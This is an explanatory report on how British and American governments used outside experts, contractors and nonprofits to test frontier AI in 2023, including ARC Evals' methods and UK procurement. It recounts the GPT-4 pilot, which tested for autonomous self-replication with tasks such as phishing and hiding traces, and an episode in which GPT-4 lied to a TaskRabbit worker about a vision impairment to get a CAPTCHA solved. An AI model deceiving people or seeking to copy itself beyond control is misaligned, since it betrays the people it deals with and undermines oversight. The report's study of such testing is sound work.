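# How governments borrowed outside experts to test AI in 2023

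## Why governments needed outside help to test AI in 2023

In 2023 the governments of the United Kingdom and the United States set out to test advanced AI models for capabilities that could endanger the public, such as giving competent help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Neither government employed many people who had done this kind of testing, so both turned to outsiders: nonprofit research groups, security contractors, university professors, staff on loan, fellows paid by foundations, and people who had recently left the AI companies.

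The models at issue are "frontier" models. Under the 2023 definition used by the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), these are general-purpose models that can handle a wide range of tasks and at least match the best systems of the day. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is a less structured exercise in which people try to make the system fail or cause harm.

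### What a test requires

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do serious harm, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to. Most of the government testing that followed was of the first type. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, an evaluator breaks the process into steps, writes tasks for the steps a novice would find hard, has the model attempt them with the best prompts and tools available, and asks specialists to grade the answers. The score means little without a comparison, such as the scores of people who attempt the same tasks using only a search engine.

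This takes skilled staff, access to the model, computing power and knowledge of the field in question.

Skilled staff were scarce because much of the know-how isn't in textbooks. Researchers pick it up by experimenting on large models, and a tester who lacks it may report that a model can't do something it can. Companies had hired most of the people with this experience. According to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, industry recruited nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and built 96% of the biggest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Industry still led in 2025, with 87 notable models to academia's one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

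Those figures describe AI research in general, but far fewer people had thought about testing for extreme risks. The author list of *Model evaluation for extreme risks* gives an idea of who they were. Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Within six months the UK government had signed up four of the 21 in some capacity. The paper described the supply of independent auditors as under-developed.

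Access was the other thing that companies held. Anyone could use the public version of a model, but that version is a poor object for testing. As Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain, its safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, limits on use can leave too few results for sound statistics, and any danger that turns up is already in the world. An evaluator wants the model before release, ideally in a version that does not refuse requests. Beyond that, access comes in degrees:

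- With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs.
- With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.
- With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect everything inside the model and retrain it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) reports that, as far as is publicly known, outside audits had mostly examined only models' inputs and outputs. Outside testers also get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that in 2025 the UK institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

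No British law requires companies to grant any of this access. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

Industry also had much more computing power than academia. According to Brookings, industry's image-recognition models in 2021 were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. But governments could buy computing power, and they needed little of it to question a model running on the company's own servers. Retraining a model or studying its internals takes far more, and the UK government backed Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, for that purpose. Specialist knowledge was the one requirement that governments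 already partly met, because their defence and intelligence agencies employ experts in weapons and computer security.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how far more queries and computing power can make up for poor access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internals each could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, but access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off a false response as the model's own. For detecting lies by large language models, the crucial step was gaining access to a single internal layer. The first two experiments used small, purpose-built classifiers, so the numbers do not carry over to a test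 for bioweapons knowledge. The results do suggest that a government could make up for poor access by spending more on some questions but not on others.

### One researcher in a department of 1,500

The British government started with little expertise in frontier AI. In June 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AI policy, had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of experience in the field and had paused a PhD that April to join.

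The count comes from Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, who was also reporting how fast the team had grown since. It covers one department and leaves out the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Still, by this count, the civilian ministry that was about to test frontier models appears to have started almost from scratch, though the team had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

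In the same report, Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said of AI in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right".

Hogarth argued that somebody in government had to test AI, because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". Hiring was quick but difficult. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest challenge it had faced, and acknowledged that it could not match what companies paid.

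### From GPT-4 to two institutes

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 brought the subject to ministers' attention. In April the British government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, and on 18 June it named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes the new body as modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic, with similar freedom to make decisions quickly. It also records that AI companies promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.

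On 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute, as Donelan (2023) told a parliamentary committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. It also directed NIST, the American measurement agency, to write guidelines for testing. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, had contributed to drafting the order. On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States used the occasion to announce its own AI Safety Institute, inside NIST.

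According to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), nine companies agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The British institute had begun such testing by February 2024.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report* (2024). President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the American institute took a new name that June. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it is now a tiny office without a permanent leader, and its staff report to the White House. It still works with outsiders. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers a chemistry test that the company Scale produced with it.

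### Seven ways to bring in an expert

An official who needs an outside expert has roughly seven options. They differ in who pays and in whom the expert answers to.

| Channel | How it works | Who pays | Whom the expert answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid partnership | An organisation shares methods or staff time | The organisation, from its own funds or grants | The organisation's management |
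| Contract | The agency buys a defined piece of work | The agency | The contractor, which owes the agency what the contract specifies |
| Advisory board | Experts comment on plans, part-time | Often nobody; sometimes the agency pays a fee | The agency for the advice, a main employer for everything else |
| Secondment | Another organisation's employee works in the agency for a fixed period | The home employer, the agency or both | Agency managers day to day, the home employer in the long run |
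| Externally paid fellowship | A fellowship programme places an expert in a public office | A foundation or other donor, usually through the programme | The host office day to day, the programme for the fellowship itself |
| Direct hire | The expert joins the public payroll, often for a fixed term | The agency | Agency managers and, above them, ministers or department heads |
| Research award | The agency funds an outside group to study a question | The agency | The group's own institution, which reports to the agency |

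The British taskforce used several of these arrangements at once. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, sat on its advisory board along with the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang joined on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Jade Leung left OpenAI to join the staff.

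Some arrangements do not fit in one row. Yarin Gal became the taskforce's research director and kept a post at Oxford. By October 2023, Hogarth had called 11 outside organisations "partners" without stating any payment amounts, so readers cannot tell from that word alone whether a group worked for free or under contract. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies take staff on temporary assignment from universities and nonprofits while the home employer pays the salary. If a foundation funds that employer, a secondment can closely resemble a fellowship.

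Formal accountability is clearest for people on the payroll. The Frontier AI Taskforce called itself a start-up inside government, but DSIT's most senior civil servant answered for its spending, DSIT ministers answered to Parliament, and the department's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy covered the Taskforce's appointees.

### Capture and four kinds of tie

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery if officials depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or spend so much time with their staff that they begin to take the companies' assumptions for granted.

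The term fits the bodies of 2023 imperfectly, because neither institute could license a model or block its release. Outsiders could instead influence the choice of risks, the difficulty of the tests and the wording of the results. Influence could also come from outside industry. A foundation that pays for experts may shape an agency's priorities, whether or not it has anything to sell.

Four kinds of tie recur in the disputes, and they call for different remedies.

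**Money held** means shares or other investments whose value an official's decisions could change, a tie that ends when the official sells them. When he was appointed, Hogarth, who had founded a venture capital fund, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools for making them safe.

**Funding received** covers grants, contracts and salaries. A recipient with no ownership stake may still want the next grant. Such ties are common in the field. For example, a research project at MIT takes money from Microsoft and IBM, according to the acknowledgements in the Brookings article on industry's influence.

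**Past or future jobs** are harder to judge. Someone who has worked at an AI company may know where its models are weak, which is useful to an evaluator, but may also have friends there or hope to return. British rules on business appointments restrict what officials may do when they leave, but they cannot remove ties from earlier jobs.

**Shared outlook** means that people make the same assumptions about which dangers matter because they have had the same training, reading and colleagues. No register records it. It is also the easiest tie to allege unfairly, since people who agree may have been persuaded by the evidence.

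### Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Many of the arguments about outside experts concern one foundation and one movement. The foundation, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research, and by 2023 it was among the largest donors to work on AI safety. Its grantees included Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, both partners of the British taskforce.

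Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, and many of its supporters give to charities that fight malaria and other diseases of poverty. Others prioritize catastrophic risks, including those from AI, because they think a small chance of an enormous loss deserves more attention than it gets. Open Philanthropy's leaders drew on the movement's ideas. Effective altruism has no formal membership, and some people who accept much of its reasoning decline the label, so any count of "effective altruists" in a government office depends on how the term is defined.

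Open Philanthropy also had links to two of the companies whose models governments wanted to test. In 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, joined OpenAI's board and stayed until 2021. The grant was a donation and brought the foundation no shares. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Taking Open Philanthropy's money did not give a research group a stake in either company.

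## Finding an evaluator: what ARC Evals could offer

An official who wanted someone to test a frontier model in 2023 had very few options. The AI companies had the experience, but hiring them would have defeated the purpose of outside testing. Even in March 2024, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (Henshall, 2024) named only one safety-testing organisation that had partnered with leading AI companies. This was METR, which was called ARC Evals until December 2023.

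Individual experts were easier to find. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to look for problems in GPT-4, and eventually engaged more than 50, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They specialised in subjects such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. But OpenAI had chosen both the people and the subjects, and acknowledged that its approach probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. A government could have hired a chemist from this group to give an opinion of GPT-4, but ARC Evals had something rarer, its own test procedure, which it had tried on unreleased models from two companies.

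### From OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center

Beth Barnes started ARC Evals in 2022. She had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and left OpenAI that summer after three years of safety and forecasting projects. She told Henshall that a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. She also said she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective from outside.

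Her project was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team. Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy leader married to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei, advised the project, according to the ARC Evals website, which described it as largely separate from ARC's other work. But when the British taskforce announced ARC Evals as a partner on 7 September 2023, the group was still part of ARC, and Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board. ARC Evals announced its plan to become independent 12 days later and took the name METR on 4 December, according to METR's list of updates.

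Barnes also had financial and legal ties to OpenAI for a time. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2024), *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, she said that she had pledged 80% of her OpenAI shares to charity and had finished selling them in 2023, so she probably still held some while her team was testing GPT-4. When she left the company, she signed an agreement not to disparage it or reveal that the agreement existed. She said she had understood this to allow true and reasonable criticism, and that separate confidentiality terms already covered most of what she could have disclosed. Officials would have lost most of the qualified evaluators if they had excluded everyone who had worked at an AI company.

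The first requests came from the companies. OpenAI approached the group through its general red-teaming programme, and Anthropic gave it early access to Claude. Barnes told Filan that companies would ask her team to run an evaluation while it was still working out what an evaluation should include. The team would agree to try one for practice, but, she said, "it's not like this is a full polished service". A government hoping to buy a finished test would have had the same problem.

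### How the test worked

ARC Evals tested models for "autonomous replication", the ability to keep running on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of themselves. Barnes told Henshall that ARC Evals started there because the tests require less specialist knowledge than tests for biological weapons, and because a system that could act fully independently would be especially dangerous, since nobody could simply turn it off.

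The American government was also interested in this danger, and the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 included testing new models for the ability to self-replicate. But Barnes told Filan that her group was not covering the specialised biological models that might help someone make a biological weapon, so an official mainly worried about those weapons would have needed another evaluator.

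A language model by itself only produces text. To find out whether it can do things, testers put it in a program that turns its text into actions, and the combination is called an agent. Barnes's interview and the ARC Evals website describe the procedure:

1. Researchers start from a story of how something very bad might happen and list what the model would have to do along the way, such as finding computers to run on. They turn these activities into tasks that they can run safely and repeat.
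2. They give the model a prompt that explains its tools and sets a task. The tools let it run code on a remote server, control a web browser and "reason out loud". One sample task was to install the best available open-source language model on a server.
3. The program asks the model for its next action. If the action is safe and legal, the program carries it out, returns the result to the model and asks for another.
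4. If an action could cause harm, the researchers simulate the result. When the model writes an email to a target, for example, they divert it to a colleague, who replies according to the experiment's instructions.
5. The researchers look at where the model gets stuck, make small changes to the prompt and try again.

The supervision makes the experiment legal but less realistic. Barnes gave the example of a model that has to find criminal groups willing to rent it servers. Testers can't let it do that, so they have to use a substitute, which may be easier or harder than the real activity.

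### The GPT-4 pilot

Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, ARC Evals tried this approach on several early versions of the model. Its program let GPT-4 run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers investigated whether this agent, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included sending a particular person a fake message to get their password (phishing), setting up a language model on a new server, and hiding the agent's traces on the current one.

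OpenAI reported that the early versions of GPT-4 were ineffective at replicating themselves. It called the evaluation preliminary and concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of self-replication.

One episode became better known than the result. The agent messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

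A TIME profile of Barnes presented the episode as proof that GPT-4 "can purposely deceive people". The episode does show that the model could produce a plausible lie when lying helped with its task. But OpenAI's report offered it as a single illustration and warned that its examples were cherry-picked. The episode doesn't show how often GPT-4 would lie, or whether it would lie in ordinary use.

### Four agents and 12 tasks

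ARC Evals set out its method more fully in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The study used four agents, three running on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. One of the GPT-4 agents used an early version of the model, and another had fewer tools.

Each agent attempted 12 tasks. One was to find two people who had recently joined a company, along with their email addresses, and another was to count the dogs in an image. One of the hardest was a complete phishing attack on a student who had volunteered to be the target. The agent had to research the student, build and host a fake login page, and write a convincing email from a plausible address. Agents drafted emails and partly built websites, but made serious errors. The researchers let nothing reach anyone outside the organisation.

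The agents completed only the easiest tasks, although they made some progress on the harder ones. ARC Evals concluded that casual users of GPT-4 or Claude were unlikely to be able to create dangerous autonomous agents. It did not claim to have found the upper limit of the models' abilities, and there were three reasons why it couldn't.

The agents were fairly basic. Soon after publication, a reader gave the dog-counting task to the ordinary version of ChatGPT, passed back only the error messages, and got reasonable answers. ARC Evals replied that it had never claimed GPT-4 could not count dogs, only that these agents had failed to do so on this occasion. In earlier tests, its staff had fixed small errors during a run, but ARC Evals no longer allowed this, so an agent could come close to finishing and fail over something trivial.

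Each agent also tried each task only once, which is too few attempts to distinguish an agent that never succeeds from one that succeeds half the time. OpenAI later ran its own replication tasks, and its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no successes in 100 trials. That result makes a true success rate above about 3% unlikely, but only for the tasks and tools OpenAI used.

The most serious gap was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples. A determined misuser who stole a model could fine-tune it for their purpose, but ARC Evals had not been able to do this with GPT-4. On a trial set of tasks, the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more than the early version did. OpenAI had fine-tuned the released version to be more helpful and less harmful, without aiming at self-replication. If that training could raise the score, training aimed at self-replication might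 have raised it further.

These scores are now out of date. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, METR had found that frontier models could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. Measuring models' capabilities has not become easier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's March 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours of human work at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

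### How a pilot differs from an audit

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce introduced ARC Evals as a nonprofit that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their systems' capabilities for "autonomous replication and adaptation" before release. This was accurate, but because the report also warned against letting companies mark their own homework, a reader could easily have concluded that ARC Evals had already done some of the outside checking.

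Chris Painter, the group's policy director, told Henshall in March 2024 that its work with companies was better thought of as research collaboration than as external oversight. That July, Barnes told Filan that the group had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no power to tell companies what to do, and could publish related research only after asking permission. She said "no one should consider us to be doing this kind of thing" until evaluators had guaranteed and adequate access and the right to disclose something about the results.

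An audit in the sense she had in mind would differ from the GPT-4 pilot in at least five ways.

| | The GPT-4 pilot | An audit |
|---|---|---|
| Right of access | OpenAI chose to grant access | A law or an industry standard guarantees it |
| Version tested | Several early versions | The version that the company will release |
| Fine-tuning | ARC Evals could not do any | The evaluator does its own |
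| Publication | The company had to agree | The evaluator may disclose results |
| Release decision | ARC Evals had no formal role | The results formally count |

These limits were already public. OpenAI's report stated in March 2023 that ARC had neither the final model nor the ability to fine-tune, and that it would need both for a reliable judgement of the released version. ARC Evals said on its website that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. The taskforce left these limits out when it announced the partnership six months after OpenAI's report. Such an announcement is perhaps not the place for them, but officials who relied on it alone would have overestimated what they were getting.

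### What an official could infer

The pilot was good evidence that ARC Evals knew how to run this kind of test. Its staff had built agents, supervised them and learned where they tended to fail, when hardly anyone else outside the companies had done so with an unreleased model. The group had also chosen which danger to test for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* names that freedom as one reason outside evaluations have legitimacy.

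An official could also conclude, with moderate confidence, that GPT-4 was not about to copy itself across the internet. The agents had failed at basic steps, so they seemed far from being able to do it. Later experience supported this conclusion. Before the release, Barnes's team had forecast how quickly the public would get GPT-4 to do things the team had thought impossible. Barnes told Filan that the surprises were at the low end of what the team had expected. She still would not rule out that some untried technique could get much more out of the model.

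That confidence did not extend to the next model, or fully to the one OpenAI released, which could process more text at once and solved some problems better than the versions ARC Evals had tested. The pilot also did not show how OpenAI would have responded to bad results. The company might have delayed the release, but it had no obligation to do so.

Confidentiality created another problem. When an evaluator needs a company's permission to publish, an official learns little from the absence of bad news, because either the tests found nothing or the company refused permission. There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed anything about GPT-4, and it published the pilot's limits along with the result. But an official had no way to check, and would have had to ask ARC Evals what it was free to tell the government in private.

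Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, thought such tests could do harm. He told Henshall that METR and others risked "safetywashing", or making continued dangerous development look safe, with tests that were far from able to guarantee safety. Painter himself said, "The evals are not ready." Leahy also pointed out that companies could withdraw access from an evaluator that criticised them. Barnes agreed that the best course would be to stop building larger models until people understood the risks better. Since that wasn't happening, she thought it better for companies to publish flawed plans for safety testing, which others could improve, than to publish none. She and Leahy disagreed more about what companies and governments would do with the tests than about how good the tests were.

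A sensible government in 2023 would have learned from ARC Evals how to test models, and obtained better access to them than the group had been able to get for itself. The group was not in a position to certify anything, because it had only 20 employees even in March 2024 and depended on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tested.

ARC Evals' successor, METR, has grown, with tens of millions of dollars in new donations in 2026, but some of the old constraints remain. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. In July 2026 outside testers were still complaining that they had only days with a model before release, often through a single usage-capped connection shared with other testers, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

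## Contracting quickly: the UK taskforce's partners and direct awards

No single evaluator could cover everything the British government wanted to test in 2023, so the Frontier AI Taskforce divided the work among outside organisations. It had named 11 partners by 30 October. The taskforce wanted results to present at the Bletchley Park summit two days later, and it bought much of the work through direct awards, which are public contracts given to a chosen supplier without competition.

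### The 11 partners

The Frontier AI Taskforce named its first six partners on 7 September. It added three in October, according to North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). It announced the last two on 30 October.

When a department signs a contract, it normally publishes an award notice with the supplier's name and the contract's value. The last column shows which partners have a notice from 2023 or early 2024.

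| Partner | Announced | Stated task | Earliest known award notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | 7 September | Assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit | None |
| Redwood Research | 7 September | Contribute to the same work | None |
| RAND | 7 September | Contribute to the same work | None |
| Trail of Bits | 7 September | Study risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet | Contract from July 2023 |
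| Collective Intelligence Project | 7 September | Develop tests of social effects, through two secondees | None |
| Center for AI Safety | 7 September | Connect the taskforce with other scientists | None |
| Faculty | October | Study how AI improves people's abilities in specialised fields, and the risks around current safeguards | Contract from September 2023 |
| Advai | October | Same description as Faculty | Contract from December 2023 |
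| Gryphon Scientific | October | Same description as Faculty | Contract from January 2024 |
| Apollo Research | 30 October | Study the risk that humans lose control of AI systems | None |
| OpenMined | 30 October | Build shared technical infrastructure for safety research | None |

The announcements do not reliably show who was under contract. The taskforce used the word "contracts" only for the October group. It described its work with Trail of Bits, a New York cybersecurity firm, as a "deep collaboration", although the firm had begun its first paid contract six weeks earlier.

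Seven partners have no known award notice from 2023 or early 2024. They may have worked for free or received grants or small payments that did not require a notice. The partners' work also differed a lot. ARC Evals was to work "closely" with the taskforce on risk assessment, while the Center for AI Safety was mainly to help it reach other researchers.

In its October update, the taskforce announced new contracts with Advai and Gryphon Scientific and promised findings for the summit, but the earliest known notices for both companies cover work that began after the summit. Either the companies had earlier contracts with no public record, or they started work before the paperwork was complete.

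### What the government bought

The table below combines procurement notices from Contracts Finder and Find a Tender, the two websites where departments publish them. It covers purchases by the taskforce and, in early 2024, by its successor, the AI Safety Institute. Both were part of DSIT, the science and technology department. Where DSIT later raised a contract's value, the table gives the original and revised figures.

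| Supplier | Work | Dates | Value | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | 24 July to 21 August 2023 | £164,700 | Framework call-off |
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | 4 to 18 September 2023 | £88,000 | Framework call-off |
| Faculty | "AI safety research services" | 5 September to 3 November 2023 | £487,325 | Direct award |
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | 18 September to 30 October 2023 | £406,100 | Framework call-off on one site, direct award on the other |
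| Advai | Research evaluation and computing capacity | 5 to 30 December 2023 | £30,000 | Framework call-off |
| Trail of Bits | Evaluation of AI safeguards | 1 January to 1 April 2024 | £255,600 | Direct award |
| Rethink Priorities | Sets of evaluation tasks | 8 January to 29 March 2024 | £155,012, raised to £232,518 | Direct award |
| Faculty | Multimodal models, jailbreaking, obscuring biological data, spear-phishing | 11 January to 11 April 2024 | £1,054,475 | Direct award |
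| Gryphon Scientific | Analysis and research | 15 January to 8 April 2024 | £267,618, raised to £392,487 | Direct award |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice | 1 February to 25 April 2024 | £195,434, raised to £293,151 | Direct award |
| FutureHouse | Biology evaluations in which the model can use tools | 5 February to 1 April 2024 | £235,084 | Direct award |

A framework is a standing agreement with one or more suppliers, and a call-off is a purchase under it. A call-off can follow a small competition or go straight to one supplier.

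The four contracts that began before the summit totalled £1,146,125, about 1% of the £100 million the government had initially committed to the taskforce. All 11 contracts totalled about £3.6 million, two-thirds of which went to two suppliers, Faculty and Trail of Bits.

Contracting was fast. The first Trail of Bits contract began 36 days after the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. DSIT's *Framework Award Form* shows that both sides signed the third on 14 September, with a start date four days later. Faculty, a London AI company, won its contract and started work on the same day. That contract ran until the day after the summit, and its entry on Contracts Finder (2023) links to the summit's web page, so there is little doubt that the summit set the timetable.

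It is less clear what the taskforce got for the price. It hired Trail of Bits three times to develop "structured foundation evaluations around cyber capabilities". Going by the figures from DSIT (2023), the first contract cost about £41,000 a week. DSIT paid £44,000 a week for the second and about £68,000 for the third. The firm may have put more people on the job or charged more for each. Outsiders can't tell which because DSIT blacked out the prices in the published form, and there were no rival bids to compare them with.

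DSIT (2024) increased the value of three of its 2024 contracts soon after they began. The Rethink Priorities and Pattern Labs contracts each grew by exactly 50%, and the Gryphon Scientific contract, originally priced in dollars, grew by 50% in that currency. Procurement rules at the time capped certain additions to an existing contract at 50%, so DSIT appears to have extended all three as far as it could without making a new award.

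The notices contain some careless errors. One notice for Faculty's £1,054,475 contract lists the buyer as BEIS (2024), the business department, which the government had broken up almost a year earlier. The notice's title is "1054475". On Contracts Finder, DSIT (2024) classed the same contract as "works", a category meant for construction. On Find a Tender, someone probably entered the publication date as the date of Rethink Priorities' contract, since the listed dates would mean it worked for more than five weeks before it had one.

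### "Only Faculty"

The Public Contracts Regulations 2015 normally required competition for contracts of this size. Regulation 32, *Use of the negotiated procedure without prior publication*, listed the exceptions. DSIT relied on the exception for work that only a particular supplier can do because "competition is absent for technical reasons". This exception applied only if there was no reasonable alternative or substitute and the buyer had not created the lack of competition by defining the job too narrowly.

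The regulation has a separate exception for extreme urgency, but it applies only if the buyer could not have foreseen the cause and did not bring it about. DSIT did not use this exception and would have struggled to justify it, because the deadline was a summit that the British government itself had called.

In *AI Safety Research Services*, the notice for Faculty's first contract, DSIT described the work as a "link to a unique capability Faculty have" but did not name the capability. To explain why it skipped competition, the department restated the law and added one sentence: "The services can only be supplied by Faculty owing to technical reasons."

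DSIT used the same sentence, with the name changed, for Trail of Bits in *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) and for Gryphon Scientific in *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024).

The claim is plausible for Trail of Bits in 2023. The job needed people who understood both computer security and large language models, and few did. Heidy Khlaaf, who was to lead the firm's work, had previously led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI. DSIT could have put that in the notice. The public record contains no comparable evidence for Faculty, so the claim remains unproven in its case.

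By early 2024 the claim was harder to believe, because DSIT was making it about several firms that did similar work:

- **Cyber evaluations.** DSIT had called Trail of Bits the only possible supplier in September 2023. In February 2024, in DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024), it gave that description to Pattern Labs.
- **Safeguards.** In January 2024 only Trail of Bits could evaluate safeguards, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024). In the same month DSIT hired Faculty to build a "jailbreaking pipeline", which is a system for getting past safeguards. Pattern Labs' contract included safeguards analysis as well.
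- **Evaluation tasks.** In DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks ('evals')*, the only possible supplier is Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. But ARC Evals, one of the taskforce's own partners, had published a set of 12 such tasks the year before.

The legal test for these awards was whether a reasonable alternative existed, and nothing in the notices indicates that DSIT looked for one. The awards can still be defended. A title such as "cyber evaluation" can cover very different jobs, a firm that could do the work in principle may have had nobody free, and DSIT may have kept fuller reasons on file. The Rethink Priorities award is the hardest to defend, because its description would fit almost any evaluator.

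Faculty's award drew the most attention. Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for 'content store'* reports that some people doubted Faculty was the only company with the expertise. Computing also cites a Byline Times investigation that counted 20 public contracts for Faculty between 2018 and 2021, and notes that the company worked for the Vote Leave campaign in 2016. Hogarth had owned shares in Faculty, which he sold. None of this is evidence that the company was unqualified, but it made a one-sentence justification unlikely to satisfy critics.

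Trail of Bits had probably not won an earlier competition for its third contract, at least, though the label "framework call-off" on its contracts might suggest that it had. The form that DSIT and the firm signed set up a "framework" that ran from 18 September to 30 October, exactly as long as the contract, and listed the procedure as "direct award (under framework terms)".

### Conflicts, ownership and publication

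An evaluator under contract to a government may also work for the companies whose models it tests, and it may want to reuse its tests or publish its findings. The contracts DSIT has released address these matters unevenly.

The Trail of Bits form from September 2023 is the only one from before the summit. Its terms consist of the form and schedules for the specification, prices and management charges. It has no special terms, and DSIT left out the standard joint and call-off schedules. Unless the specification covered them, the contract had no rules on conflicts of interest, ownership or publication.

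Later contracts have more detail. DSIT's *Short Form Contract for the Supply of Goods and/or Services* is an agreement with Gray Swan, an AI security company, for work on safeguards and hacking capabilities. It defines a conflict of interest as a clash between the duties that the supplier or its staff owe DSIT and their "financial or personal duties". DSIT decides whether a conflict exists, in its "reasonable opinion". The definition could cover a supplier with an AI company as a client, but it would be harder to apply to a supplier that only hoped to win such a client or that shared the companies' outlook.

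The Gray Swan contract also requires weekly meetings and progress reports, and lets DSIT audit the supplier's costs. If DSIT suspects a breach, it may investigate without telling the supplier why. DSIT blacked out the price and the start and end dates, so the public can check much less. This contract shows signs of haste too. In the list of documents that make up the agreement, two of the three annexes appear only as the error message "Reference source not found".

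DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6* (2024), an order to Faculty dated 20 December 2024, sets out the clearest rule on ownership. The institute owns whatever Faculty develops. Faculty gets a permanent licence to use it but must tell the institute before each reuse, and the institute can refuse with reasonable justification.

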